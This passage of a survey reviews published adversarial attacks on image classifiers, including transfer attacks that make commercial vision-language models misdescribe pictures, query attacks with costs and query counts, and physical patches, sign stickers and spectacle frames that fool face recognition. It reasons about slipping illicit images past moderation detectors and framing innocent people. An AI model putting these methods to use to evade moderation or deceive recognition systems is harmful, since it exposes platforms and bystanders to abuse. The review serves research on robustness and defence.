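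Using several substitutes is the oldest remedy. In the linear example, suppose that three substitutes each agree with the target on 60 per cent of the signs, independently of one another. Their majority then agrees on 64.8 per cent, which raises the useful part of the push from 20 to about 30 per cent of the maximum. Five substitutes would raise it to about 37 per cent. Real substitutes are less independent, so the returns diminish sooner. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) reports success rates on GPT-4o, rounded for illustration, of 13 or 16 per cent with one substitute, 41 per cent with two and 45 per cent with four. Nie and colleagues' attack had an average success rate of 60.0 per cent on six commercial models with one CLIP encoder, 81.4 per cent with three and 82.2 per cent with four.

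Varying the picture during the search also helps. Li and colleagues' method, M-Attack, crops the picture at random at every step and matches the crop to the target, so the perturbation has to work on many partial views. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found that this wastes much of the effort, because two crops that share most of their pixels can give gradients that point in almost unrelated directions. This happens because many encoders cut the picture into a fixed grid of patches, so a slight shift changes the content of every patch. Their M-Attack-V2 therefore averages the gradients of ten crops per step, which keeps what the gradients have in common and largely cancels what is specific to each crop. Without this averaging, success on GPT-6 Astra fell by 11 percentage points.

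Nie's group varied the picture and also switched off random parts of the substitute model at each step, so that one encoder behaved like many slightly different ones. When they left every part on, their average fell from 81.4 to 71.2 per cent.

The budget matters at least as much as any of these refinements. M-Attack made GPT-4o describe the wrong picture in 26 per cent of cases at 4/255, 82 per cent at 8/255 and 95 per cent at 16/255. Nie's attack had an average success rate of 47.7 per cent at 8/255 and 81.4 per cent at 16/255 across six newer models. Zhao and colleagues report that every transfer attack they tried remained weak against the GPT-6 models at 4/255.

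### When the attacker's data and model do not match

Many laboratory tests unintentionally make transfer easy because they train the substitute and the target on the same public collection of images. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) examines how a real attacker's substitute might differ from the target in its source of training data, its architecture and its class balance, meaning the proportion of examples from each category. Each of the three can match or not, which gives eight cases. The best case for the attacker is that all three match, which Alecci's group treats as equivalent to a white-box attack, and the worst is that none do. An operator may well change the class balance to improve a detector, and an outsider has no way to see that. Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025) extended the scheme to networks trained to resist attacks.

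Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, applied it to programs that tell real faces from synthetic ones. They trained five detectors on FaceForensics++, a collection of real and manipulated faces, and attacked them with FGSM, PGD and FPBA at a budget of 9/255. FPBA also alters the frequency patterns that such detectors use. They kept the class balance equal, which leaves four of the eight cases, and ran the tests on FaceForensics++ and a second collection, Celeb-DF-V2. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that the detectors misclassified.

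| Substitute's architecture and test images | PGD | FGSM | FPBA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the target's, FaceForensics++ | 99.6 | 71.7 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Different, FaceForensics++ | 89.8 | 56.5 | 59.9 | 68.7 |
| Same as the target's, Celeb-DF-V2 | 65.1 | 48.4 | 45.5 | 53.0 |
| Different, Celeb-DF-V2 | 66.7 | 49.2 | 51.5 | 55.8 |

Attacks lost 17 points on average when the substitute model had a different architecture from the target, but PGD, the strongest attack, lost only 10. The comparison is sound, and it means that an unusual architecture gives a detector little protection if the attacker can train a substitute on the same data.

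The two rows for Celeb-DF-V2 give only weak support to Serrano and colleagues' claim that attackers do not need the defender's data. The substitutes and the targets were all trained on FaceForensics++ and only the test pictures changed, so the benchmark leaves open how well an attack transfers when the attacker has to train on different data. Where the architecture was also the same, the attacker seems to have had the target network itself. PGD should then succeed nearly every time on any pictures, and it is unclear why it succeeded only 65.1 per cent of the time. The success rates also count every wrong answer, including those the detectors would have given without an attack. This inflates the rates most on Celeb-DF-V2, where the detectors were much worse to begin with. Their AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random fake above a random real picture, was 79.8 per cent there and 95.4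 per cent on FaceForensics++.

### Transfer to commercial vision-language models

Commercial models are harder to attack this way, since their makers disclose neither the training data nor the encoder. According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), plain transfer works less well on them than on open models because the substitute differs more from the target. Attacks that use several substitutes and varied inputs have still done well.

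In these experiments, the model under attack describes both the altered picture and the target picture, and a language model scores the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Li's group counted a score above 0.3 as success, while Nie's group required more than 0.5. On the scale Nie's group used, scores between 0.3 and 0.5 mean that the descriptions are related "but not highly similar", so the lower threshold counts some loose matches as successes.

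Li's and Zhao's groups also used a stricter check, which compares each description with keywords people had written for the target picture. The table gives both measures as percentages, at a budget of 16/255 and with 100 pictures per test.

| Model attacked | Attack | Measured by | Judged similar | More than half the keywords | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | M-Attack | Li and colleagues | 95 | 54 | 13 |
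| Gemini 2.0 | M-Attack | Li and colleagues | 78 | 53 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | M-Attack | Li and colleagues | 29 | 18 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | M-Attack | Zhao and colleagues | 40 | 34 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | M-Attack-V2 | Zhao and colleagues | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | M-Attack | Zhao and colleagues | 85 | 71 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | M-Attack-V2 | Zhao and colleagues | 97 | 88 | 48 |

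Newer models are not reliably safer. Against the same attack, OpenAI's models improved between 2025 and 2026 while Anthropic's got much worse. The two research groups that ran the tests used different judges. A stricter judge might explain part of OpenAI's gain, but it would not explain Anthropic's decline. The attacks have also improved. After Zhao's group added two more open models to its substitutes, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 73 per cent of pictures against GPT-6 Astra and 99 per cent against Claude Sonnet 5.5.

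Nie and colleagues ran the broadest test, with seven attacks on 24 models. Their own attack averaged 77.1 per cent on ten commercial models and 81.7 per cent on the other fourteen. It reached 77.2 per cent on GPT-5.4 and 81.6 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its results ranged from 49.2 per cent on ByteDance's Seed 2.0 to 95.5 per cent on the open model LLaVA. Not all the commercial models were their makers' strongest (the one listed as Gemini 3.1 was the small Flash-Lite version). The altered pictures also worked with questions that the attacker had not prepared for. Six models' accuracy on ordinary questions about the pictures fell from 60.7 to 16.1 per cent, and two models that the group used as moderators passed most of the unsafe pictures the group had altered.

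Longer reasoning did not make GPT-5.5 more resistant to Nie's attack, which succeeded on 64 per cent of pictures without reasoning and on 70 per cent with a high reasoning effort. Zhao and colleagues observed that the output of OpenAI's o3 sometimes mentioned odd artefacts in a picture but still described the false scene. Li's group suspects that such reasoning takes place only in text, after the encoder has already misread the picture.

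*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports success rates of 80 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 64 per cent for GPT-4 and 54 per cent for GPT-4o, again at 16/255. Only 52, 34 and 16 per cent of answers gave the attacker's chosen category, so the success rates must include other kinds of answer. GPT-4o also recognised 24 per cent of the pictures as attacks. In Nie's experiments, many of the altered pictures produced mixtures, such as geese beside a colourful dock where the original had shown a toy fire engine. A mixture may be enough for concealment if the illicit part goes unmentioned, but the lower figures are more relevant to an attacker who needs one particular false answer.

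### From these models to a moderation detector

The attackers succeeded against commercial models most of the time without knowing their data or architecture, which seems to contradict the idea that mismatch protects a target. The attacks most likely transferred because general-purpose encoders, trained on vast numbers of pictures and captions from the web, end up with similar representations. Attacks transfer less well between encoders that differ more. In a small test, *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* reports 82 per cent success on a CLIP encoder, 52 per cent on a related one, and 45 and 39 per cent on two from other families.

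A detector built on a public encoder is therefore exposed to transfer attacks even when its last layers are secret. A detector trained from scratch on material that outsiders cannot legally possess should be harder to attack, but this is an inference. None of these experiments tested such a detector, and the rates for chatbots can't be assumed to apply to it.

A transfer rate too low to hide illicit pictures reliably can still be high enough to frame someone. Suppose that a transfer attack works on 80 per cent of pictures, independently of one another. Someone who uploads ten illicit pictures then has only an 11 per cent chance that all of them pass, and a single failure may be enough to expose him. Failures matter less to someone trying to get an innocent picture flagged, because the detector still classifies the failed pictures as innocent. Even at a success rate of 10 per cent, he has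 a 90 per cent chance of at least one hit after 22 pictures.

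## Query attacks: searching with the model's own answers

In a transfer attack, the attacker finishes the picture before he sees any of the target's answers. This is unreliable when he wants one particular label. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, note that only 18 per cent of pictures made for this purpose worked when Liu's group attacked Clarifai. In a query attack, the attacker sends the target many versions of a picture and uses each answer to choose the next version. This takes longer, but he can see his progress and continue until he succeeds.

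How much an attacker learns from an answer depends on the service. A score-based attack uses the scores the classifier gives its categories, and a label-based attack uses only the final label. In 2018, the image-labelling service Google Cloud Vision returned scores, while the Google Photos app showed only labels. Someone who posts a picture on a social network usually learns only whether it stays up.

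### Measuring the slope one value at a time

Scores let an attacker estimate the gradient that a white-box attacker would compute. Take the toy detector with the score g = 2x₁ − 3x₂ and the picture (0.50, 0.30), and suppose that the attacker does not know the weights. He raises the first pixel by 0.01 and gets a score of 0.12, then lowers it by 0.01 and gets 0.08. The difference of 0.04, divided by the distance of 0.02, gives 2, which is the weight of that pixel. In general, the estimate for value i is

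ĝᵢ = [ f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h

where f is the score or a loss computed from it, h is a small step, and eᵢ is 1 at value i and 0 everywhere else. Mathematicians call this a two-sided finite difference.

The method needs two queries per value, so one gradient for an image of 150,528 values takes 301,056 queries. An attack may need hundreds of gradients. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) made the idea workable by estimating only part of the gradient at a time. Its attack picks 128 values at random, estimates their slopes, changes the values and picks again. It starts on a coarse grid of 32 by 32 pixels, which it stretches to the size of the picture, and moves to finer grids only if necessary.

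On 150 ImageNet photographs, ZOO fooled the network 88.9 per cent of the time within 1,500 rounds, or at most 384,000 queries per picture. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack succeeded on all of them while changing the pictures about a third as much. For a harder test, Chen and colleagues made the network label a photograph of a bagel as a grand piano. They allowed 20,000 rounds, or about five million queries, and the label first changed in round 15,227.

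ZOO used a step h of 0.0001, about a fortieth of a grey level. An ordinary image file cannot store a change that small, so an attacker who has to upload files would need larger steps and get a rougher estimate.

### Estimating the gradient from random directions

Ilyas's group saved queries by changing every value at once. Their attack adds a faint pattern of random noise to the picture, reads the score, and repeats this with other patterns. It then estimates the gradient as

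∇F(x) ≈ (1/σn) · Σ δᵢ · F(x + σδᵢ)

F is the score the attacker wants to raise, δᵢ is a noise pattern whose values follow a bell curve, σ sets the strength of the noise, and n is the number of queries. Each pattern is paired with its exact opposite. A pattern that raises the score more than its opposite does gets more weight in the sum, so the sum tends to point towards changes that raise the score.

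Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries per estimate, about 6,000 times fewer than finite differences need for 150,528 values, but the estimates are very noisy. In the linear detector from the previous sections, where every weight has a size of 0.001, an estimate from 25 pairs of queries gets the sign right for only 50.5 per cent of the values. As the discussion of transfer showed, the attacker can flip the decision with changes of 8.5 grey levels once 60 per cent of the signs are right. He can reach 60 per cent by averaging about 9,700 pairs, or 19,000 queries, which is 6 per cent of the number needed for the exact gradient. This is enough because, with so many values, the signs need to be right only slightly more often than chance.

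The group fed these estimates into projected gradient descent to attack Inception v3, an ImageNet network, aiming for a wrong label chosen at random for each picture. At a budget of 0.05, or about 13 grey levels, the attack succeeded on 99.2 per cent of 1,000 pictures, with a median of 11,550 queries.

Some services report a score only for the top label, so the attacker cannot see the score of the label he wants while it ranks lower. The group therefore started with a picture that already had the wanted label. The attack moves this picture step by step towards the original, adjusting it after each step so that the wanted label stays on top. The median number of queries rose to 49,624, and the success rate fell to 93.6 per cent.

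### Trying changes and keeping those that help

An attacker can also work without estimating a gradient. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes SimBA, a method that fits in 20 lines of code. It picks a random direction and moves the image a small step that way. If the probability of the correct label falls, it keeps the step. Otherwise it tries the opposite step, and if that fails too, it moves on to another direction.

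In SimBA's simplest form, each direction is one colour value of one pixel. SimBA never uses a direction twice, and its directions are all at right angles to one another, so the steps cannot cancel out. The L2 norm of the total change is therefore the step size times the square root of the number of steps kept. With the group's step size of 0.2, 400 kept steps give a norm of 0.2 × √400 = 4.

A second version, SimBA-DCT, uses smooth waves of light and dark across the whole picture. In a test on one picture, a step one way or the other lowered the correct label's probability for 98 per cent of the waves, but for only 73 per cent of the single pixels. The median number of queries on ImageNet fell from 944 with pixels to 582 with waves. But when the attacker wanted a particular label, the wave version still failed on about 2.5 per cent of the pictures after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version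 always succeeded.

Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), the random search that Croce and Hein included in AutoAttack, takes much bigger steps. It first covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each at the upper or lower limit of the budget. It then picks a square at a random position and moves each of the square's colour channels to one limit or the other. It keeps the change if the correct label's lead over the next best label shrinks. On a 224 by 224 pixel picture, the first squares are 50 pixels wide, and they get smaller as the search goes on.

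Squares work well because many image networks apply small square filters to a picture. Altered pixels have their full effect on a filter when they fill the area it covers. If the attacker may alter 36 pixels and the filters measure 3 by 3, a 6 by 6 square fits 16 filter positions, a 4 by 9 rectangle fits 14 and a 3 by 12 strip fits 10. On the ResNet-50 network, the attack needed an average of 73 queries with squares and 401 when it altered the same number of scattered pixels independently.

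At a budget of 0.05, half the successful attacks on ResNet-50 took no more than 11 queries. On another network, VGG-16, the median was one query, so the opening stripes were usually enough without further searching.

Square Attack can also expose weaknesses that gradient attacks miss. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested an MNIST network that Mądry's group had trained to withstand changes limited in the L-infinity norm, but they used changes with an L2 norm of up to 2.5. The network's robust accuracy was 36.0 per cent under PGD, even with 100 random starts, and 2.4 per cent under Square Attack. A defence that only makes gradients useless therefore gives little protection against an attacker who can read the scores.

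### Walking along the decision boundary

An attacker can use a model's scores to see whether he is getting closer, but if he sees only the label, he learns nothing until it changes. Small changes to most pictures leave the label the same, so label-based attacks work at the decision boundary, where a slight change can flip it.

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from a picture altered so heavily that the classifier already mislabels it. The attack then gradually reduces the alteration while keeping the label wrong. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, describe it as a random walk along the boundary between the wrong and correct labels. Each step combines a random move with a small move towards the original, and the attacker keeps the step only if the label stays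 wrong.

Most of these steps tell the attacker very little. HopSkipJump (2020) makes better use of the answers by combining a binary search with an estimate of which way the boundary faces. The binary search takes the current picture and the original, tests the midpoint between them, and keeps the half in which the label changes. Ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the distance. The attack then adds many small random patterns to the picture at the boundary and records +1 for each that gives a wrong label and −1 for each that gives the correct one. The average of

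φ₁u₁, φ₂u₂, φ₃u₃, …

where each u is a pattern and each φ is its recorded +1 or −1, points roughly at right angles to the boundary, into the region of wrong labels. The attacker jumps in that direction and searches back towards the original for a closer point on the boundary. The formula has the same structure as the one that Ilyas's group used, with a yes or no in place of the score.

Ilyas's group used labels in another way. They made 50 copies of a picture, each with a tiny random change, and used the share that kept the wanted label as a makeshift score. Each gradient estimate needed 50 such scores, or 2,500 queries, and the median attack took 2.7 million queries.

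Later work has tried to compare directions using fewer queries. An attacker choosing between two directions could measure the distance to the boundary in each, but this takes a binary search per direction. *ADBA* (2024) instead compares the two directions at one well-chosen approximate distance. If only one of them changes the label at that distance, it is the better one. In the paper's tests on six ImageNet networks, the method significantly outperformed four earlier label-based attacks.

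### Published query counts

The table gives median query counts on ImageNet. "Any" means any wrong label counted as success, and "chosen" means the attack had to produce a particular wrong label. The success rates for Square Attack are 100% minus the published failure rates.

| Attack and year | Answer used | Goal | Size of change | Success (%) | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 | All scores | Chosen | L-infinity limit 0.05 | 99.2 | 11,550 |
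| Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 | Top score | Chosen | L-infinity limit 0.05 | 93.6 | 49,624 |
| Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 | Label | Chosen | L-infinity limit 0.05 | 90 | 2,700,000 |
| SimBA, 2019 | Scores | Chosen | L2 average 9.53 | 100 | 7,038 |
| SimBA, 2019 | Scores | Any | L2 average 3.98 | 98.6 | 944 |
| SimBA-DCT, 2019 | Scores | Any | L2 average 3.06 | 97.8 | 582 |
| Square Attack, 2019 | Scores | Any | L2 limit 5 | 99.3 | 170 |
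| Square Attack, 2019 | Scores | Any | L-infinity limit 0.05 | 100 | 11 |

Ilyas's group attacked Inception v3, and the other figures are for ResNet-50. Guo and colleagues found Inception v3 noticeably harder to attack.

Most of the fall from 11,550 queries to 11 in less than two years comes from easier conditions. When the attack had to produce a chosen label, SimBA's median was only about 40 per cent lower than that of Ilyas's group. Square Attack's lowest figure also depends on allowing a large change to the image. A shift of 0.05 in all 150,528 values has an L2 norm of about 19, nearly five times SimBA's average. With the L2 norm limited to 5, Square Attack needed 170 queries.

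More queries cannot always make up for a small perturbation budget. Zarzecki and Arabas tried several general-purpose search methods on CIFAR-10, with up to 500 rounds of 500 candidates each. Almost every attempt failed at a budget of 0.01, but most methods changed the label of most images at 0.1. Attacks designed for neural networks might do better at the smaller budget. They also found that repeated local searches on one picture ended in different perturbations, so an operator cannot protect it by filtering out one known pattern.

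Hiding the scores increases the number of queries an attack needs but does not prevent it. Ilyas's group needed over 200 times as many queries with labels as with scores. Label-based attacks soon needed fewer, at least when any wrong label would do. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, the Boundary Attack took an average of 123,407 queries and a later variant 30,000, against 1,665 for SimBA. A few difficult pictures can raise these averages well above the median.

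### Early tests on commercial services

Almost as soon as researchers invented query attacks, they tried them on working services. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* reports using the Boundary Attack on two of Clarifai's models. In 2018, Ilyas's group altered a photograph of skiers that Google Cloud Vision had labelled correctly, using a budget of 0.1, and the service then labelled it "dog" with a score of 91 per cent. This was a single demonstration, so it doesn't give a success rate.

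Guo and colleagues ran a larger test on 50 pictures in 2019. They counted an attack as successful if it removed Google Cloud Vision's three highest-ranked labels. SimBA did this for 70 per cent of the pictures within 5,000 queries, compared with 25 per cent for a label-based attack. At Google's price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries, 5,000 queries cost $7.50.

One of the pictures showed camera equipment. The service had first ranked "camera accessory" at the top, with "gun" further down at 61 per cent. After the attack, "weapon" and "gun" came first at 94 per cent each. The researchers had aimed only to remove the old labels and had not chosen the more incriminating result. Since "gun" was already among the labels before the attack, the example may be more representative of borderline pictures than of ordinary ones.

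Clarifai also sold a detector of sexual images, which returned the probability that a picture was unsafe. Ilyas's group calculated that a million queries to it would cost about $2,400. At that rate, their median attack would cost less than $30 using scores and about $6,500 using only labels. These services have had years to change their models since then, so the reported success rates may no longer apply. The difference in cost still matters when deciding whether a moderation service should return scores or only labels.

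### Compression, detection and visibility

Most of these experiments ended as soon as the classifier gave a wrong answer. A picture on a real platform may also have to survive compression, avoid automatic detection and look normal to people. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) measured all three for SimBA, SimBA-DCT, Square Attack and their own method, ECLIPSE. The task was to make a 12-category network classify photographs of cats as dogs.

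ECLIPSE tests a sample of pixel values, uses the classifier's scores to estimate how steeply the score changes with each one, and blurs those estimates so that neighbouring pixels change together. It uses a substitute model to choose which parts of the picture to concentrate on. It needed a median of 8,125 queries with the substitute and 9,880 without it.

To test compression, the researchers saved the altered pictures as JPEG files, the most common format on the internet. They counted a picture as surviving if it lost less than 0.05 of its confidence score. To test detection, they trained a simple classifier on each attack to tell altered pictures from originals by their frequency patterns. They scored the classifier by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To test visibility, they asked 127 people to rate pictures from 0 (not altered) to 3 (very visibly altered).

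| Attack | Survived JPEG (%) | Lost less than 0.3 of the score (%) | Detector's AUC | Rated 0 or 1 by people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.63 | 27.2 |
| SimBA-DCT | 1.3 | 4.7 | 0.73 | 82.3 |
| Square Attack | 15.3 | 26.7 | 0.96 | 8.9 |
| ECLIPSE | 18.7 | 89.3 | 0.50 | 62.6 |

JPEG compression discards fine detail, which explains why the coarse squares and blurred changes survived it better. Without the blurring, ECLIPSE's survival rate fell from 18.7 to 0.7 per cent. Coarse changes are easier to see, though, and no attack did best on every measure.

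Panebianco and colleagues conclude that ECLIPSE has "adversarial success" after compression in 89 per cent of cases. That figure is too generous, because it counts every picture that lost less than 0.3 of its score as a success. ECLIPSE stops as soon as the score for "dog" passes 0.5, so even the median loss of 0.15 can bring a picture back below 0.5. The survival rate of 18.7 per cent is the safer figure, and it is only slightly better than Square Attack's.

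The low survival rates do not prove that compression is a good defence, because almost any processing can push a picture back across the boundary if the attack stopped just past it. Biggio and Roli argued that a serious attacker has no reason to stop there. He could push the score further or compress each version himself before sending it, but the study tested neither.

Guo and colleagues called SimBA's changes imperceptible, but more than half the survey's participants rated its pictures as very visibly altered. SimBA changes scattered pixels sharply, which produces specks that people notice even when the L2 norm is low. The participants were mostly young and knew to look for alterations, so a busy moderator would probably notice fewer. The survey also used a budget of 0.05, while the other two tests used 0.1, so the changes in the pictures that survived compression would have been easier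 to see than the table suggests.

### What a query costs on a real platform

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese and colleagues, states the sceptical view of this research in its title. The phishing study that NIST reported supports this view, since the attackers relied on simple edits. An attacker doesn't need thousands of queries if a crude edit works the first time.

The total number of queries is also a poor measure of what an attacker risks. On a paid labelling service, every query costs the same fraction of a cent. On a social network, an accepted upload carries almost no risk, while a flagged one may get the account closed or lead to a police report. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore proposed in 2023 to count only the flagged queries.

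This matters most when the attacker is trying to hide an illicit image. Someone who starts from such an image and alters it little by little gets flagged at every query until the attack succeeds. An attacker who moves along the classifier's boundary gets flagged whenever a query lands on the illicit side. If a label-based search took 10,000 uploads, and the platform flagged half of them and closed each account at its third flag, the attacker would use up nearly 1,700 accounts on one image, and every flagged upload would leave evidence against him. Operators can also look for long runs of nearly identical uploads.

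Panebianco and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who needs many queries must use several accounts and spread out the requests, but they do not think this makes the attack much less feasible. Their experiments give little support for this view, because they used a network they chose themselves in place of the remote service, and nobody was trying to stop them.

Flags are less of an obstacle when the attacker wants to frame someone. He starts from an innocent picture, so the platform accepts his failed attempts, and the first flag means he has succeeded. But while every attempt passes, the accept-or-remove answers don't show him which changes bring the picture closer to being flagged. The Boundary Attack avoids this problem by starting from a picture that the detector already flags, but for some categories he would have to possess and upload illegal material.

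An attacker avoids most of these obstacles if he can query the same detector somewhere else. If a company sells its moderation model as a public service that returns scores, anyone can refine an altered picture there and upload only the finished version to a platform that uses the model. Client-side scanning gives him the same opportunity because the detector runs on his own device.

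## Attacks with physical objects, and impersonation in face recognition

In the attacks described so far, the attacker edits an image file and sends it to the classifier. An attacker who wants to fool a camera can change only the object in front of it, not the distance, angle or light, and the camera's processing also changes the picture before the classifier receives it.

### What survives printing and distance

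Printing alone can destroy a faint perturbation. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) fooled face-recognition networks with digital photographs after changing the face's pixels by an average of 1.7 levels. Printing a perturbation and scanning it back in introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, more than enough to erase an attack of that size.

Distance also removes detail. A road sign looks an eighth as wide from 40 feet as from 5 feet, so it covers a sixty-fourth as many pixels. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) add in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* that the attacker cannot alter the background, which changes as a car approaches. A physical perturbation must therefore be stronger than a digital one and confined to the object.

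### Averaging over many views

The standard solution is expectation over transformation (EOT), a method from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. The attacker looks for an altered surface x' that solves

maximise E_{t∼T}[ log P(y* | t(x')) ] − λ · E_{t∼T}[ d(t(x'), t(x)) ]

Here x is the object's original colouring, and each t turns a colouring into a picture with a particular angle, distance, lighting and amount of camera noise. T is the range of views the attacker expects, and E is the average over them. The first term is the average log-probability of y*, the label the attacker wants. The second is the average visible difference d between the altered and the original object, and λ sets how much that difference counts.

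Suppose there are only two views. One pattern gives the target label a probability of 99 per cent from the front and 1 per cent from the side, while another gives it 60 per cent from both. The average logarithm of the probability is −2.31 for the first and −0.51 for the second, so EOT selects the second. The search uses ordinary gradient steps, but each step averages the gradients from a random sample of views.

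Athalye's group tested the method with two 3D-printed objects, a turtle and a baseball, on the ImageNet network Inception v3, whose parameters they knew. They took 100 photographs of each object while walking around it. The network gave the turtle the label they had chosen, rifle, in 82 photographs and another wrong label in 16. It labelled the baseball as espresso, also the chosen label, in 59 and gave other wrong labels in 31. The turtle's other wrong labels were often revolver, holster or assault rifle. Such labels may be good enough for someone who wants an innocent object to look like a weapon.

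EOT needs a larger perturbation to cover a wider range of views, and the attack is not guaranteed to work outside that range. The simulated views for the printed objects included every rotation and lighting from half to double the normal brightness, but the camera distance varied by only a fifth.

### A patch for any scene

In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues extended the averaging to the rest of the picture. They computed a small, conspicuous patch by pasting it into many photographs at random positions, sizes and angles. The finished patch works without any knowledge of the scene, and others can print and use it, as with universal perturbations.

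In their demonstration, the network VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table as a banana with 97 per cent confidence. With the printed patch beside the banana, it labelled the scene as a toaster with 99 per cent confidence. In digital tests, the patch also worked far better than a picture of a real toaster. Brown and colleagues think the patch works because these networks must give a whole picture one label and learn to pick out the most striking object. They expect that a system that labels every object separately would label the patch as a toaster and still find the banana.

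The patch transferred only weakly to a phone app that had not been used to compute it, and only when it filled much of the picture. Still, unlike an edited file, a physical patch affects pictures that other people take. The person who uploads such a picture may not know that anything in it is adversarial.

### Stickers on road signs

Eykholt's group attacked a stop sign with black and white stickers that resembled graffiti. When designing the stickers, they averaged over photographs of real signs as well as simulated changes, because simulation can miss physical effects. They also penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce.

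They mainly attacked a classifier they had built to recognise 17 American road signs. They photographed the sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. The classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45" every time, though sometimes with less than 40 per cent confidence. They then filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour and checked every tenth frame. The attack succeeded in 84.8 per cent of those frames. Against a second classifier, it succeeded at 80 per cent of the fixed positions and in 87.5 per cent of the sampled frames.

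These rates depend on two advantages that an attacker on the road would not have. The researchers knew the classifiers' parameters, and they cropped each picture by hand so that the sign was always in the expected place. With roughly random crops, the rates fell to about 70 and 60 per cent. A car's software also has to find the sign before classifying it. Other researchers objected, in papers including *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), that object detectors, the programs that find objects in a scene, resisted the attack. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their attack did fool detectors.

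### Tests on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system in real driving conditions. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) got a much less alarming result from a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They borrowed or rented four recent car models from popular brands and tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from them.

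They rebuilt three published attacks, including Eykholt's, and prepared each one on two substitute models. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, which made 30 combinations of attack, substitute, car and sign. The researchers tested each combination on three drives. Without stickers, the cars recognised the signs on every drive. With stickers, two combinations hid the sign on all three drives and the other 28 never did, a success rate of 6.67 per cent. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent for transfer between research models.

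Both successful attacks were on the same car's stop-sign detection. One used Eykholt's attack, which had transferred between research models only 18.9 per cent of the time. The attack with the best published record, at 89.8 per cent, failed on every drive. An attacker therefore cannot predict from laboratory rates which car he will fool. Because one car failed completely, manufacturers cannot rely on the low average.

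Wang and colleagues suspect that the cars' memory is a major reason for the failures. Three of the four car models remembered a sign after seeing it for one second and forgot it only after passing its position, even if the researchers had removed it a minute earlier. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90 per cent chance of working at each, it hides the sign only 35 per cent of the time. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that does not exist, because the attack has to work only once. Over the same ten moments, an attack with a 10 per cent chance of working at each succeeds 65 per cent of the time.

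The arithmetic is right, but memory explains little about these drives. The one car without memory resisted every attack, and the car the researchers fooled had it. The attacks more likely failed because they transferred poorly from the substitute models. The researchers also ran the tests on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, at 5 miles per hour, so the cameras had each sign in view for longer than they would have on a road.

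### Avoiding recognition and passing for someone else

*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, by Kilany and Mahfouz, divides face recognition into two tasks. Verification checks whether two pictures show the same person, for example when someone unlocks a phone. Identification searches for a face among many known people, as a surveillance camera might. An attacker can try to avoid recognition, which researchers call dodging, or to impersonate a particular person. Dodging is usually easier because it is an untargeted attack.

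Impersonation can make a face recognition system falsely report an innocent person at the scene of a crime. Sharif's group mention an attacker who confuses the police by making surveillance systems in distant places report the same person at the same time, but they did not test this.

Dodging can also implicate someone. The networks in the experiments always returned the most likely person on their list unless the operator set a minimum confidence. A wanted man who dodges such a system may therefore cause it to record a stranger's name, even though he wasn't trying to impersonate anyone in particular.

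### Printed spectacle frames

Sharif and two of his co-authors tested both kinds of attack on themselves. They printed patterned spectacle frames on glossy paper, at about 22 cents a pair, and stuck them to real glasses. The patterns had to work on many photographs of the wearer and tolerate small movements of the frames. The researchers also favoured smooth patterns and printable colours.

They attacked two networks, one that could recognise ten people and one that could recognise 143, and had full access to both. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows and kept a neutral expression. Dodging worked on 80 to 100 per cent of the images. The table gives the results for impersonation, with targets chosen at random. The last column counts only images in which confidence in the target exceeded 85 per cent for the smaller network and 90 per cent for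 the larger one.

| Wearer | People known to the network | Target | Recognised as the target (%) | Above the threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Milla Jovovich | 87.9 | 48.5 |
| B | 10 | Wearer C | 88.0 | 75.0 |
| C | 10 | Clive Owen | 16.1 | 0 |
| A | 143 | John Malkovich | 100 | 100 |
| B | 143 | Colin Powell | 16.2 | 0 |
| C | 143 | Carson Daly | 100 | 100 |

Success depended heavily on the pair of faces, and six pairs are too few to estimate how often a random attacker could pass for a random target. The threshold stopped two of the attacks completely, but the networks then accepted only about 92 per cent of genuine images.

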